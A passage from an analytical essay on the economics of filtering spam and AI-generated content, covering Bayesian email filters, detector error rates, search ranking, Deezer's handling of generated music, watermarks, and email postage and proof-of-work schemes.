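| pharmacy | 380 | 10 | 380 / (380 + 20) = 0.95 |
| offer | 600 | 75 | 600 / (600 + 150) = 0.80 |
| tonight | 20 | 90 | 20 / (20 + 180) = 0.10 |

Suppose a message contains all three words. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.076. Multiplying the opposite probabilities, that each word points to wanted mail, gives 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.009. The combined score is

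0.076 / (0.076 + 0.009) = 0.894

Graham's filter blocked anything above 0.9, so this message narrowly gets through. Without "tonight" it would score 0.987 and go to the spam folder. Ordinary words lower a message's score as strongly as suspicious words raise it, so a friend can mention a pharmacy without being blocked.

Graham's filter combined the spam probabilities of the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5. It included the hidden parts of each message, where "ff0000", the code for bright red text, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. A later version, described in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, also took into account where a word appeared. For example, "free" had a spam probability of 98 percent in a subject line and 65 percent in the body.

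Multiplying the probabilities treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. But a message that mentions a pharmacy is also likely to mention a prescription, so the filter counts nearly the same clue twice and produces a score that is too extreme. For this reason, Sahami and colleagues doubted that their probabilities were very accurate. The error does little harm if the score still falls on the correct side of the threshold.

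Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted mail, but he had trained and tested it on his own mail. He wrote a lot about Lisp, a programming language that no spammer had ever mentioned to him, so the word worked almost like a password. One spam message got through because it happened to name several programming languages and his friend Morris. Brunton quotes researchers who found that results varied much more between users than between filtering methods.

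### What a lost message costs

A wanted message that a filter marks as spam is a false positive. Graham thought that for most people a false positive was about ten times as bad as a spam message in the inbox. A ratio like this determines where the threshold should be. Suppose losing a wanted message is *k* times as bad as seeing a spam message, and the filter gives a message a probability *P* of being spam. Blocking it does less harm on average than delivering it if

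(1 − *P*) × *k* < *P*

which is the same as *P* > *k* / (*k* + 1). If *k* is 9, the threshold is 0.9, as in Graham's filter. Sahami and colleagues set theirs at 99.9 percent, which implies that a lost message is 999 times as bad. At Rao and Reiley's 3.5 cents for each spam message, Graham's threshold values a lost message at about 32 cents and the stricter one values it at $35. Either could be right, since losing a newsletter hardly matters and losing a job offer matters a great deal.

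Sahami and colleagues tried their filter on one person's mail. They trained it on 2,593 messages from the previous year and ran it on all 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 spam messages and wrongly flagged 3 of the 177 wanted ones. Those three were unimportant. Two were news stories, and the other was a junk message that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam". But at three a week, the filter would wrongly flag about 150 messages a year, and some of them would probably be important.

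Spam folders make false positives less harmful because people can retrieve misfiled messages from them. Graham pointed out that this protection gets weaker as filters improve. People stop checking a spam folder that almost never contains a wanted message, and a single wanted message is easy to overlook in a full folder.

### Misspellings, pictures and borrowed prose

Spammers soon began replacing letters with digits to get past lists of forbidden words. This works badly against a filter that learns, because honest people almost never write the misspelled word. Once users have reported a few such messages, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

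Other spammers put their text into pictures, which left the filter few words to count, so it had to rely on the sender, the links and the picture itself. Spammers still use this trick. The security company Kaspersky's annual report, *Spam and phishing in 2025*, describes scammers who moved QR codes from the message into attached documents, probably to avoid filters.

A third method was to pad the advertisement with borrowed prose, such as a passage from a novel. Neutral words have no effect on Graham's filter, which uses only the fifteen most telling words, but words that are common in wanted mail can lower a message's score. One more word as innocent as "tonight" would lower the score of the pharmacy message above from 0.894 to 0.48. Spammers can't easily know which words are innocent for each person, so a filter trained on one person's mail is hard to fool this way. A filter that serves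 millions of people has to rely more on what they have in common, which a spammer can guess.

A large provider has another advantage, though, because one user's spam report can help train the filter for everyone else. Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Today's "Report spam" button does the job of the second. When a spam campaign targets a million users, reports from the first few hundred can keep it away from the rest.

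Spammers therefore started voting too. At Yahoo, they used accounts they controlled to mark their own spam as "not spam", so that the filter would learn to deliver it. A provider then has to judge the voters as well as the messages, for example by ignoring accounts that keep marking mail from the same few senders as "not spam".

Spammers also exploit companies whose mail spam filters trust. In 2025, according to Kaspersky, scammers found ways to put their own text into automatic notifications from Google Forms and invitations from OpenAI. Google's and OpenAI's own servers sent these messages, and Kaspersky notes that the Google ones looked authentic to most spam filters. Blocking all mail from those servers would stop the scams, but it would also block a lot of wanted mail.

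### Eleven cents a mailbox

A filter takes about the same work however many mailboxes it protects, so a large provider spends little per user. When Yahoo had about 500 million mail accounts, it spent about $55 million a year on filtering, or 11 cents per account. Users paid nothing directly. Yahoo paid for the filtering because it showed them advertisements, and a mailbox full of spam would have driven them to another provider.

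Filtering costs a small organization far more per mailbox. If a firm with 200 employees pays an engineer $100,000 a year and the engineer spends a quarter of their time on spam, the firm pays $125 per mailbox a year, more than a thousand times as much as Yahoo. Many firms therefore bought filtering from specialists such as Barracuda and Proofpoint. The firm lists the specialist's server in its MX record, and the specialist checks the mail and passes on what it considers safe. This is why Proofpoint ranks so high in Berezin's count.

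Firms also have more to lose than most individuals, because an employee who sends a payment to a scammer can cost a firm more than years of filtering. Rao and Reiley's figure of $6.5 billion a year for fighting spam is over a hundred times what Yahoo spent. Email thus did produce a market for paid filtering, but the buyers were mostly organizations, and spammers paid nothing toward it. Individuals got filtering free with their mailbox, but they saw advertisements and occasionally lost a message.

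### From 88 percent to 45

In 2010 about 88 percent of the world's email was spam. Kaspersky (2026) puts the share at 44.99 percent for 2025, 2.28 points lower than in 2024. Its figure covers scams, phishing and malware as well as unwanted advertising. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords or money.

The fall is larger than the percentages suggest. At 88 percent, there were about seven spam messages for every wanted one. At 45 percent, there are about four for every five wanted ones, roughly a ninth of the earlier ratio. Some of the change may come from growth in wanted mail, such as receipts and notifications, rather than from a fall in spam. Security companies' figures also differ because each company sees different mail. Barracuda examined 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 and found that one in three was malicious or unwanted, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered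 Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*. Kaspersky's figure for December 2025 was 51.8 percent.

All these figures count mail before filtering. Suppose someone gets 55 wanted messages a day and, at today's share, 45 spam messages. If the filter misses one spam message in a hundred, about the rate that follows from Rao and Reiley's figures, this person sees one about every two days. At the 2010 share, they would have been sent about 400 spam messages a day, and four would have reached the inbox. Spammers carry on because a blocked message costs them almost nothing, and a few respond to better filters by sending more.

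### Generated spam

Barracuda worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago to examine unsolicited and malicious email it had collected between February 2022 and April 2025. Like Graphite, the team measured its detectors' errors on text from before ChatGPT. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 language models had written 51 percent of the spam, but only 14 percent of the emails used for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as, say, a chief executive and asks an employee to transfer money. A fraudster who hopes to steal a large sum from one firm can justify spending an hour on an email.

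The sample contained only messages that Barracuda had caught, so it leaves out any generated spam that got past its filters. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* covers phishing that did get through and that employees then reported. Generated messages made up 1 to 4 percent of these reports until they jumped to 56 percent in December 2025, then fell to 40 percent in January 2026. Such a large swing in two months looks more like a few big campaigns than a steady change in how scammers work. The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) gives the highest figure, nearly 86 percent of phishing campaigns over six months, but it counts any use of AI, not just text written by a model. Barracuda, Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 all sell protection against such mail, so alarming numbers are good for their business.

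By Kaspersky's count, spam's share of email fell between 2024 and 2025, although language models were by then writing about half of spam. This makes sense if the cost of writing had never limited spam. Spam's share was higher in the fourth quarter of 2025, at 49.26 percent, than in the rest of the year, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

The messages are now better written. Barracuda found that generated emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, and that attackers seemed to be testing different wordings on filters and readers. The generated emails were no more urgent, so the scams were much the same. Bad English is now a less useful sign of a scam.

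Tailoring a message to its reader makes a bigger difference. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which a program searched the web for each person's email address and a model used the results to write them an email. People clicked on these emails almost three times as often as on generic phishing. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details.

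Three times as many clicks would not be enough for a pill seller, who would need at least five and a half times the sales, but it could be enough for a thief. Suppose a scammer takes $1,000 from each victim and finds one victim per 12.4 million generic messages, the rate at which Storm made sales. The scammer then takes in about $81 per million messages. If tailoring triples the number of victims, it adds $161 per million messages and costs $150. Scammers who find victims at a higher rate than Storm made sales gain much more from tailoring. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. In its experiment, fully automated emails and human experts' emails both had a success rate of 54 percent.

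### Filters that read for meaning

Graham predicted that spammers could beat a word-counting filter only by making their mail indistinguishable from a person's ordinary mail, which he thought would severely constrain them. Language models have weakened that constraint. When a model reworded spam, up to 73.7 percent of it got past SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, at a cost of about 0.17 cents a message. Swapping words with the help of a dictionary got at most 0.4 percent through. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that criminals can now buy a $6,000 kit that automates the rewriting.

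Filters can still use some signals after a spammer rewords a message. The spammer still has to send it from some address and ask for a click, a password or a payment. Proofpoint now tries to detect the intent behind that request because generated text is erasing more familiar signs, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026).

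Language models are good at this kind of reading. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than those on sale today, sorted 381 emails with 97.25 percent accuracy and no false positives. The test was too small to show that false positives are rare enough for everyday use. Even if all 381 emails had been wanted, a true false positive rate of 0.8 percent could have produced none by chance. At that rate, someone who gets 50 wanted messages a day would lose one every two or three days.

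*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 19,800 variants of 3,300 real emails. Both detected phishing well without any training examples but struggled to separate spam from valid email. Phishing is fraud whoever receives it, but the same special offer on shoes can be spam to one person and welcome to another who signed up for it. The text alone often isn't enough to tell which it is, as with the stock tips at Enron.

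Reading every message with a language model would also be expensive. Checking a 200-token email with GPT-6 Luna, using 500 tokens of instructions, costs about 0.0075 cents, or $75 per million emails. That is half of what it costs to write a million tailored emails with the same model, but more than twice what it cost to send a million from a rented botnet. For someone who receives 100 messages a day, checking them all would cost $2.74 a year, about 25 times what Yahoo spent per account. Google and Microsoft run their own models and presumably pay less than list price, and prices are falling. For now, though, a provider of free mailboxes has good reason to filter most mail with blocklists, reputation and word counts, and to use a language model only for messages that are still in doubt.

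## How search engines, platforms and detectors filter generated text

A mail provider has to decide what to do with every message that arrives, while a search engine only has to pick the ten or so pages to show first. A page ranked sixtieth stays online but gets almost no visitors and earns almost nothing, so ranking does for the web much of what the spam folder does for email. Ranking can also hide legitimate pages, just as spam filters can hide legitimate messages. People can look through a spam folder for a lost message, but few people will look through sixty results for a lost page.

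Publishers with very low costs may respond to stricter ranking by producing more, as spammers did when filters improved. This is a good reason for a search engine to penalize whole sites, not just individual pages.

### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

Google bans "scaled content abuse", which means making many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add nothing for users, and copying or stitching together other people's pages. The rule applies to content "no matter how it's created", so a thousand worthless pages written by freelancers would break it, but one useful generated page would not. Google recommends generative AI for researching a topic and for adding structure to original work. Sites that break the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results.

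Two other rules target practices that resemble the misuse of trusted email addresses. Links from other sites help a page rank, much as a good sender reputation helps an email arrive, so people try to exploit the reputation of someone else's site. Some buy an expired domain and fill it with unrelated pages, such as casino advertising on a former elementary school's site. Others place pages on an established site to benefit from its ranking, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site.

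Google introduced its current rule on mass-produced pages in spring 2024, along with ranking changes. Its *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reported that these changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent, though Google itself decided what counted as low quality. The search consultancy GSQi's *August 2026 Google spam update case studies* describe a site of thin affiliate pages, which exist to send visitors to a shop for a commission. After the update, the site disappeared from the results for over 14,000 searches. A detector typically gave the blocks of text at the bottom of the site's pages a 97 percent or higher chance of being AI-generated. Cases like this show that Google can wipe out a site's traffic, but they don't show how many similar sites escaped.

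### What appears in search results

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* measured how often AI-generated articles appear in Google's top results. In June 2025, Graphite collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms and ran the English articles and listicles through the Surfer detector. The detector classified 14 percent of them as AI-generated and the rest as written by people. Among articles in first place, it classified only 7 percent as AI-generated.

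Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles in Graphite's tests and missed 0.6 percent of generated ones. If its error rates are the same on search results, the correction for detector errors, (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*), reduces the 14 percent to about 10 and the 7 percent to about 3.

About half of new articles were generated at the time, so generated text looks heavily underrepresented in search results. Some of this gap would exist however Google treated generated text, because search results include many articles that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Google also favours pages that many others link to, and Visokay and colleagues found generated text least often on the best-linked sites. A search engine that ranked pages without regard to who wrote them would therefore still show mostly human writing.

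For each search term that returned both human-written and generated articles, Graphite also picked one of each at random and compared their positions. The human-written articles ranked higher, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. This test is fairer because it holds the subject constant, but it doesn't control for the article's age or the site's reputation. For a publisher deciding whether to generate articles, the loss of visitors matters more than the reason for the lower ranking.

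### Did ranking stop the growth?

The evidence on timing is mixed for Graphite's guess that poor search results put publishers off generated articles. Google finished rolling out its changes on 19 April 2024, and Graphite's earlier study put the start of the plateau in May 2024. In its newer study, which used three detectors, the share of generated articles was still rising that November and levelled off only in early 2025. Publishers may have needed several months to notice the lost traffic, but an explanation that allows for any delay is hard to test.

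The share could also have levelled off without Google's intervention, because a new technology usually spreads more slowly once the keenest users have it. By early 2025, most publishers who wanted cheap articles may already have switched to AI, while newspapers, hobbyists and universities had their own reasons to keep writing articles themselves.

If search ranking caused the plateau, the generated share should have levelled off on sites that depend on search traffic and kept rising on others. The findings of Visokay and colleagues weakly support this, since most of the recent growth was on sites that few others link to, such as those of small firms. A dog-walking service with a generated home page doesn't compete with newspapers for popular search terms. Ranking probably did discourage publishers who depend on search traffic, but neither study shows how much of the plateau it explains.

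### Ninety thousand songs a day

The music service Deezer has better data on what happens when a platform filters by origin. Since January 2025 it has used a detector to find fully generated tracks, which it keeps out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and since June 2025 it has also labelled them. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

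Much of that small share was fake. Some people upload generated tracks and have programs play them repeatedly to collect royalties. Deezer classed up to 85 percent of the streams of generated tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8 percent of streams across its whole catalogue. At 85 percent, the legitimate streams of generated tracks would make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

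Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI tracks' low share of streams to keeping them out of recommendations. Listeners may also not want them. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a report by Luminate, a music data company, that found declining interest in AI music. New tracks by unknown musicians also rarely attract many listeners, whether or not they were made with AI.

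People who come to Deezer from other services provide a rough comparison. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of more than 53,000 who joined in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. Generated music therefore reaches listeners on other services, often without their knowledge. But one track in a library of hundreds is a small amount, so the comparison doesn't show how much Deezer's filter reduces listening.

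Deezer's filter did not reduce uploads of generated music. In August 2025 the service was receiving nearly 30,000 generated tracks a day, and its head of research told Michigan Public (2025) that much of this music was essentially spam. The number tripled in about a year while the filter was running. Uploading another track costs almost nothing, but Deezer has to store it. In July 2026 the company announced that it would delete generated tracks that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months.

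Deezer says its detector misses about 2 generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. The detector looks for faint traces that music generators leave in the sound and that people usually can't hear. At first it recognized only certain generators, and Deezer's researchers acknowledged that people could get around it. Text has no equivalent of these inaudible traces, so a text detector can analyze only the words.

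### What a flag is worth

How far to trust a detector's flag depends on how common generated text is among the texts it checks. With *g*, *s* and *e* again standing for the generated share, the share of generated texts caught and the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − *g*) × *e* / (*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *e*)

Suppose a detector catches 98 percent of generated texts and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones, roughly what Graphite measured for two commercial detectors on web articles. The table shows its results on 10,000 texts.

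| | 1 percent generated | 50 percent generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated texts it flags | 98 | 4,900 |
| Human texts it flags | 198 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 67% | 2% |

When generated text is rare, two out of three detector flags fall on people who wrote their own text, compared with only one in fifty when half of all text is generated. Each flag therefore becomes more believable as generated text spreads, but an honest writer's chance of being flagged stays at 2 percent.

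A lower false positive rate matters most where generated text is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 human text in 10,000 and caught 97 percent of generated ones, it would flag 97 generated texts and about one human text in the first column.

### Current error rates

Detectors can now reach that level on text that is entirely human or entirely generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose language models that were asked to judge each text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of the fully generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the general-purpose models did about as well.

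A detector that makes no errors on 9,687 texts could still have a true error rate of about 3 in 10,000, and smaller tests leave room for much higher rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested two detectors on 200 human texts and found no errors, which could easily happen even if the true error rate were 1 percent.

Missing generated text is a bigger problem for detectors than wrongly flagging human text, especially when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained a detector on Meta's older models and set it to flag 1 percent of human abstracts. It caught over 99 percent of the rewrites by one new Meta model but only 3.8 percent of those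 by the next, Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary was very different. The version of the Pangram detector on sale in September 2026, since replaced, wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's.

Running a separate detector for every model doesn't solve this, because the false positives add up. With 23 detectors, each set to a 1 percent false positive rate, Nakajima and Mizuno caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged about one human abstract in eight. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1 percent of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Email filters also have to keep up with changes, but users report the spam that gets through. Few readers can reliably report the generated articles that a detector misses.

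Detecting generated text also costs more than writing it. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to check text with GPT-6.1 Sol, which they found as good as trained detectors. Pangram's list price came to $376. The documents averaged 751 words, and checking one with Sol cost 2.7 cents, nearly 40 times the cost of writing a longer page with GPT-6 Luna. Checking a billion pages once at that price would cost $27 million, which Google could afford but a small search engine probably couldn't.

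### Texts that are partly generated

The low error rates apply to texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, but many texts are now written by both. Detectors and researchers disagree on how much AI help makes such a text generated. Desai and colleagues included some human texts in which a model had changed about 2 percent of the words, or 12 words in a 600-word essay. They count these as AI prose in their benchmark, whereas Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. They therefore left Pangram out of that part of the test, since a mismatch with the benchmark would not have meant that Pangram was wrong.

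For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but they flagged between 38 and 80 percent of the edited ones, depending on the detector and the period. The researchers then ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises generated text, and the detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of the model's texts, including abstracts it had written from scratch. An author who asks a model for help with English would therefore be more likely to be flagged than a cheat who uses a humanizer.

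The model in this experiment was told to make the prose sound more human and to change at least something, so its editing was not very light. A tool that only fixes commas might cause fewer flags.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared measurable features, such as variety of vocabulary, across more than 270,000 AI-edited texts. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and used its words more evenly. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and the use of words less even, so edited text isn't just a weaker form of generated text. A program using these features could tell edited text from generated text, but had much more trouble telling edited text from human writing.

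A "mixed" label is more accurate but harder to act on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Desai and colleagues instead ask who had the ideas and who wrote the prose, which at least separates a person who needed help with wording from one who had nothing to say. But Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in their test, recognized only 81 percent of cases where AI had written or reworded the prose for a person's ideas. No detector can tell whether anyone checked the facts, which is what mattered in Willison's definition of slop.

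### Watermarks and signatures

A model's developer can make its text easier to recognize by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one method, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half, differently for each word, and the model slightly prefers words from the favoured half. Ordinary writing draws about half its words from the favoured half. If a watermarked text draws 70 percent, it has 140 favoured words out of 200, and an unmarked text would have at least that many about once in a hundred million times. The method needs long texts because an unmarked 20-word comment would have at least 14 favoured words, the same 70 percent, about once in 17 times.

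A watermark is strong evidence that a particular model produced the text, but a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote it, since the writer may have used a model without one or had another model reword the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and spammers and content farms would probably be among the first to do so.

Signed provenance records do for files what DKIM does for email. A camera, program or publisher attaches a signed record of where a file came from, and anyone can check the signature. A newspaper could use one to prove that an article came from its newsroom, but not that a person wrote it, because a reporter can paste in generated text and sign it. Copying the words into another page also loses the record. Most honest writing has no such record, so a search engine can't penalize pages for lacking one,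 though it could favour signed pages from publishers with a good reputation.

### Generated text that people want

Email filters work partly because nearly everyone agrees about what they should block, but there is no such agreement about generated text. In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, 41 percent of streaming users wanted a way to filter out fully generated music, while 61 percent said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Deezer plans to give its users a switch that removes generated tracks from their search results.

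In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that slop meets a real demand. Almost everyone would like to read or watch something that nobody makes because the audience is too small to pay for it. They also point out that critics have been wrong about popular art before. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, and Rockwell now has his own museum.

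The arithmetic supports the argument about small audiences. A guide to repairing an unusual sewing machine might get 300 views, which earn 60 cents at $2 per thousand. No publisher would pay a writer $200 for it, but even GPT-6 Astra can write it for 7 cents. Having someone check the guide would cost $4.17, which is more than it earns. The cheapest way to serve these readers is therefore to publish instructions that nobody has read, and these readers are also the least able to find a better source. Someone who asks a chatbot for the same guide at least knows that a model wrote it.

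A filter that removes all generated text would also remove some pages that people want. Google's rule is meant to remove only bad pages. That requires judging quality, which is much harder than judging whether a page was generated.

### Platforms that earn from what they should filter

Spammers paid Yahoo nothing, but a platform that shows advertisements beside generated videos or articles earns money from each view. Google needs good search results, but it also places advertisements on other people's websites and takes a share of the income, sometimes from the kind of page its ranking is supposed to push down.

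Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, work out when good material can survive on a platform that pays the same for every view. In their model, *m* producers each make one item, and each reader has time for a share *σ* of the items. A good item is worth *d* more to a reader than a poor one, and a reader who wants to pick out the good ones has to spend effort worth *c*. Good work can survive only if

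*m* × *σ* × (1 − *σ*) × *d* > *c*

With 20 items, time for half of them and a difference of 1, the left side is 5. If *c*, the effort of choosing carefully, is 10, readers stop doing so, and producers then have no reason to make anything good. If *c* is 2, good work can survive. The payment per view doesn't appear in the condition, so raising it can't help good work survive if readers find that work too hard to recognize. Better search and clear labels can help, because they reduce *c*.

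The model is purely theoretical and not fitted to data from any platform. It also assumes that readers look at the same number of items however bad they are, in which case a platform that earns a fixed sum per view has no reason to care about quality. Real users can leave, so an advertising platform gains from filtering if it loses more views when bad material drives people away than it gains when that material fills their time.

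Deezer earns most of its money from subscriptions, and a subscriber pays the same however many tracks they play. It therefore loses little by hiding generated music, and it can advertise that it does so. One company doesn't prove the rule, but Deezer's incentives are much closer to a mail provider's.

### Who would pay for a filter

Organizations have started paying for filters, as they did for email. Deezer has licensed its detector to others in the music business since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to find generated songs in its charts.

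A person who checks 20 pages a day for generated text with GPT-6.1 Sol, at 2.7 cents a page, would spend about $197 a year. A search engine can check a page once and use the result for everyone who searches, so its cost per user would be far lower. Kagi, a subscription search engine without advertisements, offers filters for generated material. Its subscribers care enough about their results to pay for them, which gives it a clear reason to filter well, but most people are used to free search.

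AI assistants that search the web and summarize what they find also act as filters. Reading a 1,000-word page costs about 0.27 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.013 cents with GPT-6 Luna. An assistant can therefore read and discard a whole page for less than a tenth of the 3.5 cents that a person's glance at it costs, based on Rao and Reiley's figures. The user pays for this through a subscription, or the developer pays and recovers the money some other way.

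So far, AI assistants don't seem to choose sources much better than Google does. Graphite found that 18 percent of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated, compared with 14 percent in Google's results, although it tested the assistants with far fewer questions. Publishers have noticed that an assistant's answer can send them customers. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results as well as the rankings.

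## Attempts to charge email senders: postage, computing puzzles and deposits

Even very low postage would have made Storm's pharmacy campaign unprofitable. At a quarter of a cent per message, a million messages would have cost $2,500 to send, more than 600 times the $3.93 they earned. Since the early 1990s, researchers and companies have proposed making senders pay money, spend computing time or put down a deposit that honest senders get back. The difficulty each time was to deter spammers without driving away people whose mail is welcome.

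### Postage

In early 2004 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, predicted at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would not be a problem in two years. Campus Technology's *Pay Per Send* (2004) attributed his optimism to electronic postage. Spam made up 56 percent of email at the time and about 88 percent six years later.

*Markets for Attention* (Sunder, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) reported two laboratory experiments in which people who had to pay for email sent fewer messages and chose them more carefully. A charge for each message cut traffic more than a flat fee for access, according to a summary in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006). The experimenters also hoped that postage would help recipients judge a message before reading it, but recipients didn't take it as a sign of importance. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian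 think tank, one of the team proposed letting senders choose the amount of postage and letting recipients keep it.

Recipients may have been right to ignore the stamp, because postage shows only how much the sender hopes to gain from a message. A dishonest mortgage broker, for example, hopes to gain more than an old school friend does.

A flat fee also stops every message that is worth less than the fee to its sender, however much the reader wants it. At a quarter of a cent per message, a volunteer who runs a discussion list with 1,000 members and 20 messages a day would owe $50 a day, or about $18,000 a year. A seller who makes $50 on each sale could cover the same postage with one sale per 20,000 messages. EFF (2006), the digital rights group that John Gilmore co-founded, argued that because sending email is free, a group can grow from a dozen friends to half a million people without much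 money.

### Puzzles that cost computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. The recipient's server would refuse mail that arrived without a solution. A puzzle like this, which takes much more computation to solve than to check, is called proof of work. A few seconds of computing per message would barely affect an ordinary person, whose computer sits idle most of the day, but a spammer with millions of messages to send would run out of time.

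The best-known computing puzzle is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. The sender's computer computes the hash of the recipient's address, the time and a counter. If the result doesn't start with enough zeros, the computer changes the counter and tries again. Finding a result that starts with 20 zeros in binary takes about a million tries on average (2 to the power of 20), and each further zero doubles the work. The recipient's server can check the answer with one calculation. A spammer can't reuse a solution for other recipients, because each solution contains one recipient's address.

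In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle should be for two kinds of spammer.

A spammer who buys computers pays about $1 a day for each one, including electricity and the connection, and wants perhaps another $1 a day in income. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return. At 0.1 cents, a computer has to send 2,000 messages a day to earn $2. A puzzle that takes 43 seconds per message limits it to about that many. An ordinary computer sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so most people would never notice the limit.

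This half of the calculation was probably too pessimistic. Laurie and Clayton took their response rate of about one sale in 33,000 messages from newspaper reports, and the rate measured for Storm four years later was about 370 times lower. At Storm's income per message, a computer that costs $1 a day would have to send about 254,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that took about a third of a second per message would have prevented that.

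But a spammer who hijacks computers doesn't pay for them. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines, a reasonable guess given that a single virus, MyDoom, had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider. They wanted to limit spam to one message for every 100 legitimate ones. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so the million machines could send only 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 each. To enforce that limit, the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds to solve, nearly six minutes.

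Laurie and Clayton's slides used the British provider's logs to estimate how such a puzzle would affect honest customers. They reported that 1.56 percent of machines sent more than 250 messages a day, though some of these were mailing lists, which the scheme would have to exempt. Thirteen percent sent more than 11 in an hour, which is about as many puzzles as a computer could solve in that time. A computer could clear its backlog overnight, so most of these customers could still have sent all their mail, but with delays. Someone who sent a dozen emails in quick succession would have waited over an hour for the last one to leave.

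The result depends heavily on how much spam is acceptable. If the target were one spam message for every ten legitimate ones, each hijacked machine could send 2,500 messages a day and the puzzle would take 35 seconds. Spam would still fall by about 95 percent from its 2004 level, and the limit of about 100 messages an hour would affect fewer than 1 percent of honest machines. Laurie and Clayton had reason to set a stricter target, because the best filters already let through only six spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. Few people would rebuild the email system for a puzzle that did worse than a filter they could buy. Providers could have combined puzzles with filters, but spammers could also have hijacked more machines.

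Supporters of proof of work mostly replied that not every sender should get the same puzzle. Adam Back pointed to CAMRAM, a scheme that would require a puzzle only for a first message between strangers. In the mailing list post *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) granted that this might change the numbers, but thought it would bring many complications. Paul Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed setting puzzles only for mail that a filter had already flagged as suspicious. An honest sender whose mail was wrongly flagged would then lose some computing time instead of the message.

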